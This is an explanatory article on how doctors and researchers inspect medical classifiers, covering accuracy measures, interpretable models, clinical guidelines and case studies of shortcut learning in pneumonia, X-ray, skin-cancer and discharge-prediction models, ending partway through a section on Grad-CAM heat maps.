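# Inspecting Medical Classifiers: Their Reasoning, Their Agreement with Clinical Guidelines and the Patients in Their Training Data

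## What does it mean to inspect a medical classifier?

A medical classifier is software that assigns a patient, a scan or a record to a category, such as "malignant" or "high risk of death", or estimates the probability that it belongs there. Some classifiers are simple enough for a nurse to work out on paper, while others are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can follow their arithmetic from the pixels of a chest X-ray to the word "pneumonia". Most American hospitals now run predictive software inside their electronic records, usually to estimate which inpatients are likely to get worse. Inspecting a classifier means finding out what its outputs depend on, and its inspectability is how far a person can do that.

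Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target for such software because treatment is urgent and the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses. COMPOSER-LLM, the system in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025), computes a risk score every hour from the time a patient enters the emergency department. When the score passes 0.75, the system notifies a nurse. Scores nearer 0.50 were often false alarms, so when the score is between 0.50 and 0.75, a language model lists possible diagnoses. The system then notifies the nurse only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model also finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

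Suppose such an alert brings a doctor to the bed of a 70-year-old man. She has a few minutes and would like to know what the alert is based on, since a falling blood pressure calls for a different response from a mistyped temperature. She also needs to know whether acting on it fits accepted practice, because antibiotics and large volumes of fluid can harm a patient who does not have sepsis. And she has reason to wonder whether the developers trained the model on patients like him.

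### From labelled cases to an alert

Developers train a classifier on past cases. Each case has inputs, such as age, pulse, laboratory results or the pixels of a scan, and a label, the recorded answer the classifier has to predict. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that its outputs move closer to the labels.

Some labels are more reliable than others. After an operation, a pathologist can examine a tumour and determine whether it was malignant. But the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) treat sepsis as a clinical diagnosis that no single test can establish or exclude. A sepsis label therefore comes from someone's judgement or from a rule applied to the patient's chart, and a classifier trained on it learns any errors it contains.

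A model with many internal numbers can also fit chance patterns in its training data, which statisticians call overfitting. It then performs very well on the old cases and much worse on new ones. *Beyond AUC* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual precaution of splitting the cases into a training set, a validation set for tuning the model's settings and a test set that the developers keep back for the final measurement. But a test set from the same hospital as the training data reflects the same scanners, habits and patient population. External validation is a stricter check because it tests the model on patients from other places or periods.

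What comes out of most classifiers is a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it leads to action. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through this choice for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Call the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman with cancer B, and its harm to a woman without cancer H. The two balance at the probability t for which

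t × B = (1 − t) × H.

At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, B is nine times H, meaning that surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range at 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from medical rather than statistical reasoning, since it expresses a view about harms. For sepsis alerts, the trade-off also depends on the care setting and available resources, as *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) points out, so two hospitals can get quite different alerts from identical software.

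### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who really are ill. Take 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease, and a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
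|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| No alarm | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The classifier catches 90 of the 100 ill patients. It also raises false alarms for 10% of the 900 healthy patients, which adds another 90 alarms. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 90 out of 180, or 50%. On a ward where only 1% of patients are ill, the same classifier would raise 9 true alarms and 99 false ones per 1,000 patients, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 8%.

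Common diseases have the opposite effect. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the 10% threshold produced 414 true positives, 164 false positives and 20 missed cancers. Sensitivity was 95% and specificity only 64%, yet the positive predictive value was 72%, because almost half of the women had cancer. Positive predictive value is more useful to a doctor responding to an alert, because sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients whose true diagnosis is known, and, as Van Calster and colleagues note, nobody knows the diagnosis at the time of the prediction.

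Two further measures describe the probabilities themselves. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarises how well a classifier ranks patients across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUC measures only ranking, so dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no woman would then cross the 10% threshold.

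Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration. The women in the test had 23% more malignancies than it predicted, so a surgeon who relied on its probabilities would have underestimated the risk of cancer.

A classifier can score well on all of these measures for a bad reason. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays by picking up the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Such a model looks accurate until doctors use it on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

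### What there is to inspect

Someone who wants to look beyond a medical classifier's accuracy figures can examine how its inputs affect its outputs across all patients, or why it gave a particular result for one patient. They can also examine the record of who was in the training data, how the developers tested the model and where it is known to fail.

The vocabulary for inspecting medical classifiers is unsettled. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use "interpretability" for a model's general logic, "explainability" for the reasons behind a single prediction and "transparency" for matters such as model structure, training data and population coverage. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with the Canadian and British regulators, uses "transparency" to cover interpretability and explainability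 as well. Mamalakis, de Vareilles and colleagues (2024), in *The Explanation Necessity for Healthcare AI*, call explanations "global" when they cover a whole dataset and "local" when they cover a single patient.

Some models have logic that anyone can read in full. One is the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which hospitals across England use. Staff take six measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each adds up to 3 points, depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. A total of 5 or more means the patient needs urgent review, and staff should consider sepsis if they suspect an infection. A total of 7 or more means the patient needs an emergency assessment.

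The 70-year-old man might score 7, with 3 points for new confusion, 2 for oxygen and 2 for a fast pulse. His daughter might then mention that he has had dementia for years and is no more confused than usual. Because the doctor knows exactly how the score was added up, she can take away the 3 points herself, and it falls to 4, below the level for urgent review. She may still be worried about him, and the college tells staff to let such worry override the score.

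Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and small decision trees are similarly readable. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and neural networks are opaque. For these, developers often supply a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. One widely used method, SHAP, divides the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk among the inputs. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%, and SHAP attributes +2 points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map of the regions that most influenced the output.

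These explanations resemble the NEWS2 chart, but the points on the chart are the model itself, whereas a SHAP breakdown or a heat map is a second calculation about the model and can be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model actually used. A heat map that highlights the tumour will look sensible to a radiologist whether or not the model used it.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that opacity matters when it gets in the way of a purpose. He names two purposes that an opaque classifier puts at risk: making sure that the model will work on new patients, and knowing when to overrule it. He is answering the objection that medicine already tolerates much opacity elsewhere, since few clinicians could explain how a CT scanner works and the action of many drugs is poorly understood.

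Both purposes require more than the logic. A points score does not show which patients its designers derived it from, and a doctor could memorise the whole NEWS2 chart without learning where it had been tested. That information has to come from the record. The FDA and its partners consider it good practice for manufacturers to describe their training and test data, summarise clinical studies, and disclose known failure modes and any patient groups the data represent poorly.

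### Clinical guidelines

"Accepted practice" is written down in clinical guidelines. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) defines these as statements with recommendations for improving patient care, based on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A medical body convenes a panel, which examines the studies on each question and words its recommendation to match its confidence.

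For the 2026 sepsis guidelines, a panel of 69 people from 23 countries issued 129 statements, 46 of them new. The panel "recommends" some measures and, more weakly, "suggests" others. It rates the certainty of the evidence separately, so a strong recommendation can rest on very uncertain evidence. The panel recommends norepinephrine over dopamine as the first drug for raising blood pressure in septic shock, based on high-certainty evidence, but it also recommends antibiotics within about an hour for probable sepsis, based on very low-certainty evidence. The certainty is presumably that low because few researchers would run a trial that withheld antibiotics.

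The advice on antibiotics also shows why comparing an alert with a guideline takes interpretation. If sepsis is possible but not probable and the patient is not in shock, the panel suggests a rapid investigation first, with antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely, it suggests holding off on antibiotics and monitoring the patient. The doctor, or whoever designed the alert, has to decide whether a risk score of 0.8 means "possible" or "probable", and the right treatment depends on that decision.

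### How the three questions come apart

The doctor wanted to know what the alert was based on, whether it fit accepted practice and whether the model suited her patient. Good answers to any two of these questions don't guarantee a good answer to the third.

Even if the developers trained the sepsis model at her own hospital, on patients much like hers, and its alerts lead to treatment the guideline supports, the score might still rise mainly because a colleague has already ordered blood cultures. Doctors order them when they suspect an infection, so the order predicts sepsis well. But an alert based on it adds nothing to what doctors already suspect, and it misses the patients nobody has suspected.

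A model can also have a clear basis and suit the local patients but depart from accepted practice. The qSOFA score counts three bedside signs, so anyone can understand it, and a hospital could test it on its own wards. But the SCCM panel recommends NEWS, NEWS2 or either of two other scores over qSOFA as a single screening tool for sepsis. Models trained on records can depart further from accepted practice. One rated asthma patients as low-risk because the intensive care they received had reduced their complications.

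NEWS2 has readable logic and the panel's backing, but it is unsuitable for some patients. The Royal College of Physicians says it should not be used for children under 16 or pregnant women, whose bodies can respond differently to acute illness, and warns that it may be unreliable after a spinal cord injury. A doctor could confirm that a pregnant woman's score was calculated correctly and still be misled by it.

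Developers can build part of this last check into the software. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, the model that produces the hourly scores in COMPOSER-LLM. COMPOSER is designed to detect cases unlike those it was trained on, including cases with faulty or missing data. It marks them "indeterminate" and makes no prediction, which leaves the judgement to the doctor.

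## What have doctors found by looking inside accurate classifiers?

The model that rated asthma patients as low-risk came from a mid-1990s American research project on pneumonia, a lung infection. Researchers at several institutions wanted to know whether machine learning could help decide which patients needed a hospital bed. A classifier would estimate each patient's probability of dying. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay.

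*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which neural networks were the most accurate classifiers. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. The paper explains why the researchers still decided not to use them on patients.

Another method in the project was less accurate than the networks but produced if-then rules that anyone could read. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took this rule to the project's doctors, who consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The doctors decided that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice trouble with their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals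 admit them at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

So the rule described the records correctly, but using it to send patients home would have been dangerous. Each label recorded whether a patient had died after treatment, whereas the decision to admit depends on what would happen without treatment. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld the care that kept asthma patients alive. Further testing on similar records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same prompt care.

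The researchers inferred that the more accurate neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern because the rule-based method had, but nobody ever saw it inside a network. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining a network without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else a network might have learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network could have learned to rate them as low-risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that they could change by hand.

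The doctors based their explanation on experience, and neither account gives figures on how quickly asthma patients reached care. There is no record of harm because no hospital used the networks to decide on admissions. But the danger doesn't depend on these details, since any treatment that saves many lives in a vulnerable group will make that group look safe in the records.

### A readable model built from curves

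Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a readable model that was also accurate. The dataset covers 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. It describes each patient by 46 features, including age, medical history, blood tests and X-ray findings. The researchers trained their model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

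Statisticians call this kind of model a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It adds up contributions from single features and from pairs of features:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale on which contributions can be added while the probability stays between 0 and 1. The constant β₀ sets the baseline risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the contribution of one feature, such as age, at each of its values. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features.

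Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. A straight line fits body temperature poorly because both low temperatures and high fevers are bad signs. In the pneumonia model, the temperature curve was low between 36°C and 40°C, somewhat higher below 36°C, and much higher above 40.5°C. A fever above 41.5°C added at least one point to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of dying by at least 2.7.

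The pairs capture effects that two separate curves would miss. For example, the risk of death rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. Caruana and colleagues suggest that these young adults had lived into adulthood with childhood cancers that doctors had not cured.

The training program first fits the single-feature curves, building each from many small decision trees. It then looks for pairs of features that would reduce the remaining errors. There are 1,035 possible pairs of 46 features, and the researchers kept the 10 most useful. The finished model therefore consists of a constant and 56 graphs, few enough for a doctor to look at every one.

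On the test patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for another ensemble of trees. These differences are small. Out of 1,000 random pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, the readable model would rank about 14 more correctly than logistic regression. More importantly, making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The 2015 comparison did not include a neural network, although Caruana later described the model as equal to the best networks that the project had trained on the same data.

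### What the curves revealed

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time in a graph. Two other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since doctors may treat such patients earlier and more aggressively. The 1990s project had missed both patterns because its rule-based method had produced no rules about them. Caruana added heart disease and an obstructed airway to these examples in the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*.

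Other graphs exposed quirks in the record-keeping. The curve for heart rate was high at very low and very high rates, as expected, but it barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found that the dataset contained no patients with a recorded rate in that range, which includes almost every healthy adult. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, because the people who compiled the data had entered a zero whenever staff had not measured the rate or had assumed it was normal. If a hospital entered a true rate of 80, the prediction would rely on a part of the curve that was not based on any data.

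Zeros also stood for missing results of a blood test for urea, which can indicate kidney damage. Patients without a result had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. Like the order for blood cultures in the sepsis example, a missing urea result reflects how ill a doctor already thinks the patient is.

The graphs also show small, unexplained jumps in the risk of death at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement changed people's insurance or habits, and whether doctors treated patients over 85 differently. They say the jumps could also be due to chance, particularly the one at 86, where the estimates were less certain. A random forest trained on the same patients may well contain similar jumps, but nobody would notice them or look for an explanation.

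### Repairing the asthma term

Because the model is a sum, a doctor can delete or redraw one graph without changing the others. To use invented numbers, suppose a patient's risk of death is 11% before adding the asthma term. The odds of death are then 0.11 / 0.89, or about 0.124, and the log-odds are −2.09. Suppose also that the model has learned an asthma term of −0.3.

| Asthma term | Log-odds of death | Predicted risk |
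|---|---|---|
| −0.3, as learned | −2.39 | 8.4% |
| 0, after deletion | −2.09 | 11.0% |
| +0.3, as redrawn by doctors | −1.79 | 14.3% |

If the hospital admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it would send this patient home using the learned term but admit them using either repair.

The edit takes seconds, but choosing the new value is difficult because the records contain few asthma patients who went without prompt treatment, and withholding treatment to find out would usually be unethical. The +0.3 therefore has to come from medical judgement. The repaired model will probably also look worse in testing, since the test patients with asthma did die less often. Caruana writes in his slides that a model is "rewarded with high accuracy" for predicting patterns like this.

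Correlated features are another problem. Many people with asthma also wheeze or have a chronic lung disease, and the dataset records both. If the developers removed the asthma column before training, the curves for wheezing and lung disease could pick up much of the same pattern, which would be harder to recognise there. Caruana therefore advises developers to leave suspect features in the data, train the model, and edit the graphs afterwards.

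Even that may not remove the whole pattern. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors have changed the asthma term to +0.3 but nobody has questioned a term of −0.3 for chronic lung disease. For a patient with both conditions, the two terms add up to zero and the predicted risk is 11%, as if the patient had neither. Someone has to find every graph that carries the pattern, and the graphs show only associations. Retraining the model with a feature added or removed can also change the shapes of the other features' graphs.

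Whether a term needs repair also depends on what the model is for. Caruana points out that an insurer who predicts how many customers will die in order to set premiums should leave the asthma term as it is, because those customers will receive the usual care. The term does need repair if the model will be used to decide whom to admit.

Reading every graph becomes impractical as models grow. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a second model on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days. It used 3,956 features and was about as accurate as the best opaque model they tried, but it had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers therefore listed only the terms that contributed most to the risk of particular patients. One patient with a predicted risk of 93% had been admitted 19 times in the previous twelve months. Such a list explains a single prediction well,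 but a dangerous term that affects only a few patients could still go unnoticed if no one reviewed those patients.

### Chest X-rays that gave away their hospital

The pneumonia records had a column named "asthma", so the researchers knew what that input meant. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, which mean nothing individually. Earlier programs for reading scans were easier to understand because people had decided what they should look for. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a mammography program, approved by the FDA in 1998, that searched for clusters of at least three bright spots and for lines radiating from a common point. A neural network instead learns its own visual features during training, and it can use any feature that helps to predict the label.

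Researchers have found many such shortcuts. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers for collapsed lungs became less accurate when researchers excluded X-rays showing a chest drain. DeGrave recounts that investigators tested a skin-cancer classifier already approved for sale in Europe and found that marking the patient's skin with purple surgical ink affected its outputs.

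A classifier can also use the hospital an X-ray came from as a shortcut. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%) images. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

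The high AUC was misleading. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each source separately, its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, both well below the combined result. The AUC depends on comparisons between ill and healthy patients, and many comparisons in the combined test paired an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH. Telling the hospitals apart was enough to get most of them right. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

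A second network, trained only to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was that technicians mark left or right with a small metal token placed on the patient, and the tokens differed between hospitals. But most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

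To test whether the pneumonia network exploited these differences, the researchers built training sets that differed only in the hospitals' pneumonia rates. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network performed about equally well on new images from those hospitals (0.739) and on images from Indiana (0.732). When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on new images from those two hospitals but fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana.

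This experiment is stronger evidence than the original gap between 0.931 and 0.815, which had other possible causes. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the result there was imprecise. The hospitals also labelled their images differently, and at Mount Sinai an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

Training and testing at a single hospital might not avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two locations used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

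### Shortcuts in the COVID-19 models

In 2020, many research groups announced neural networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes a weakness in how several groups assembled their data. These groups took their positive images from one collection, mostly figures from scientific publications, and their negative images from another. Any difference between the collections, such as lettering, cropping or the patient's position, would therefore predict the label perfectly.

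The three researchers rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images and 112,120 negative ones, and trained networks on it in the same way. DeGrave later reported an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same collections and 0.76 on images from hospitals in Spain, a loss of about half the advantage over chance. Networks trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on images from the rebuilt dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

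Heat maps of the networks' outputs often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. To test the markers directly, DeGrave and his colleagues swapped them between one positive and one negative image. For the negative image, the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the positive images, also raised the predicted probability.

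When the researchers cropped every image to its central 75%, which cut off the markers known to serve as shortcuts, the networks were no more accurate at other hospitals. DeGrave's explanation is that the images contained many redundant shortcuts, so a network that lost one could use another. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) later showed that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness can also serve as shortcuts, which cropping cannot remove.

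Better data did help. The researchers trained new networks on positive and negative images collected from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. This dataset was about a twentieth the size of the earlier Spanish one, but the AUC on outside images rose from 0.70 to 0.80.

The study also found a limit to external validation. In both datasets, men were more likely than women to have COVID-19, and the networks could predict a patient's sex from an X-ray. A classifier that relied partly on sex would keep some of its accuracy at the second hospital, even though that accuracy did not come from detecting disease. So while a large drop in accuracy at a new hospital is good evidence of a shortcut, a classifier whose accuracy drops only slightly may still be using one.

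These models probably did little damage. DeGrave considered it safe to assume that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked. The developers of several of the original models had inspected them and reported no shortcuts, but they published heat maps for only one to three images each. Joseph Janizek, one of DeGrave's co-authors, said that a system may appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that problems become clear only when many are examined.

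### Altering an image until the answer changes

Another drawback of heat maps is that they show where a classifier's evidence lies but not what it is. If a map highlights a mole, the classifier may have responded to its colour, its outline or a reflection from the camera flash. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues inspected five skin cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. They altered each photograph until the classifier changed its answer, then asked dermatologists how the photograph had changed.

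The task was to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps for the public, and the researchers extracted their models from the apps' installation files. ModelDerm and DeepDerm came from academic research, and the fifth classifier imitated the winner of a 2020 competition. Developers of other well-known classifiers declined to share theirs. The study used a 2018 version of ModelDerm because its developers would not release a newer one approved for sale in Europe.

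The researchers first tested the five classifiers' accuracy on 282 photographs that could not have been in any of their training data and whose diagnoses had been confirmed under the microscope. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily. The cases were probably difficult, since doctors had considered every one worth a biopsy.

The next step was to train a generative model, a neural network that produces images, for each classifier. It takes a photograph and a target, such as a 90% probability of melanoma, and returns an altered photograph. The training rewards it for meeting three conditions:

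- A second network, which learns to spot artificial images, cannot tell the altered photograph from a real one.
- The classifier's output for the altered photograph is close to the target.
- The generative model can turn the altered photograph back into something close to the original.

Together these conditions favour small, realistic changes that affect the classifier's output. For each original image, the researchers made one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. These altered images are called counterfactuals because they show how the picture would have had to differ for the classifier to give a different answer. In an older version of the technique, the generative model could also change features that did not affect the classifier's output, so the researchers modified the training to discourage this.

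They then discarded pairs in which the classifier's answer had not changed, and pairs with visible flaws. That left versions of 192 photographs for each of the five classifiers. Of these photographs, 100 came from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, and 92 from ordinary cameras.

Two board-certified dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version had been classified as malignant. For each pair, they decided which image looked more like melanoma and described every difference they could see. They typed their descriptions freely until each had completed 100 pairs. The researchers then grouped the answers into a standard list, which the dermatologists could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist roughly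 24 hours.

Finally, the researchers counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction. The table gives some of the main findings.

| Feature | Effect on the classifiers | Dermatologists' practice |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the growth | Towards melanoma in all five, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Also a sign of melanoma |
| Irregular network of pigment | Used by DeepDerm, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection on dermatoscope images | Also a sign of melanoma |
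| More colours in the growth | Usually towards melanoma | Also a sign of melanoma |
| More textured surrounding skin | Towards benign in Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction varies by classifier | No established use |
| Pinker image overall | Towards benign in DeepDerm, towards melanoma in Scanoma | No established use |

Darker pigment was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. In this respect the classifiers had learned something dermatologists would recognise. ModelDerm's exception probably arose because its developers had trained it only on photographs from ordinary cameras.

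The features of the surrounding skin are harder to judge. Brown spots can reflect age or years of sun exposure, which is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. Skin texture may indicate which body part was photographed. Darker surrounding skin made the classifiers more likely to predict melanoma, but the darkness could come from shadows, camera settings or skin tone. The overall tint of an image is the clearest shortcut, because it depends on the lighting and the camera.

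DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of tint by shifting the colours of all 20,260 images in their dermatoscope collection by computer and running the classifiers again. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's estimate of malignancy and raised Scanoma's, which matched the dermatologists' notes. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to reverse the classification of a borderline growth, so the same mole could get different results under different lighting.

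Researchers cannot yet test most of the other features this way, because they cannot alter a pigment network, for example, without changing something else in the picture. For those features, the only evidence is what the two dermatologists noticed. The differences they noted most often may not be the ones that influence a classifier most, since a doctor can overlook a subtle change that has a large effect on it. The dermatologists could also describe only what they had words for, so this method could miss a classifier's reliance on a pattern that no human would recognise.

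Even so, Lang, Traynis and Liu (2023) note in *Explaining counterfactual images*, a commentary on the study, that the results are medically useful because doctors were involved. A programmer could have seen that a patch of skin had changed, but would not have known that an irregular pigment network is a recognised sign of melanoma and that skin texture is not.

Of the five classifiers, Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but others were more accurate at recognising melanoma, which complicates the idea that a classifier should reason like a doctor. Some mistakes were also reasonable. For example, Scanoma called one benign growth malignant partly because of its dark colour and irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the research team said they would have ordered a biopsy too.

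### Shortcuts in clinical notes

Language models that read doctors' notes can use words as shortcuts. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, inspected a classifier that predicts whether a patient will go home the day after planned spine surgery. They built it from BioClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on medical text, using the records of 1,956 operations at one academic hospital. After 438 of these operations, the patient went home the next day.

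To keep the answer out of the data, the researchers used only notes from the day of the operation for patients who went home the next day. They then applied SHAP to the individual words. "Discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the words that contributed most to a prediction of early discharge. The notes contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", so the classifier could repeat a plan the surgical team had already made.

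Cho and colleagues replaced the most influential of these words with a blank marker in the training notes and trained the same model again. They left the test notes unchanged, so any difference in results came from what the model had learned.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 61% | 66% |
| Sensitivity | 68% | 57% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

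The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The retrained model had a better Brier score and made fewer false predictions of early discharge, but it missed more of the patients who did go home. The original model had a higher AUC, so the researchers would have preferred it if they had looked only at that measure.

The experiment does not establish that removing these particular words caused the improvement, because Cho and colleagues did not test whether blanking out random words might have a similar effect. A language model can also sometimes infer a missing word from the rest of the sentence. In their example, they removed only "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", and the remaining words still suggest an early discharge.

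As with the asthma term, whether the words are a problem depends on how the prediction is used. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the language they removed was legitimate planning. A classifier that finds the surgeons' plans could help a manager who needs to know how many beds will be free tomorrow and has no time to read every note. But a surgeon who wants an independent opinion on whether a patient is ready to leave would only get their own plan back.

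## Do explanation methods show what a classifier really uses?

DeGrave's team used heat maps to identify the left-right markers as a possible cue, and Cho's team used SHAP to identify the word "discharge". Each team then ran an experiment to test whether the classifier really used the cue. Few researchers run such tests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a systematic review of 490 radiology studies published between January 2016 and January 2021, of which 179 included explanations and only one formally measured how good they were.

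A more common check is to ask doctors whether an explanation looks right. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and gave them an average score of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. All 100 came from X-rays that the classifier had labelled correctly, and the clinicians could judge only whether the highlighted region made medical sense, not whether the classifier had used it.

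### Heat maps and hidden patches

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used methods, builds a heat map from numbers inside the network. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, applied it to a network that reduces an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels to a grid of 10 × 10 squares. Each square holds 1,024 numbers, which record how strongly the network detected each of 1,024 learned visual patterns there. For every pattern, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if the network detected slightly more of it. This rate of change is the gradient. The value of the heat map at square u is then

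L(u) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u))

where Aₖ(u) is the strength of pattern k in that square and αₖ is the pattern's average gradient. Squares that count against the diagnosis are set to zero. The software stretches the result over the X-ray and colours it.

In a network built like this one, the values of all the squares add up to the diagnosis's score, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, if negative values are kept. The map therefore breaks the score down by location. But it is coarse, because each square covers 32 × 32 pixels and, by that stage of the network, also carries information from the surrounding image.

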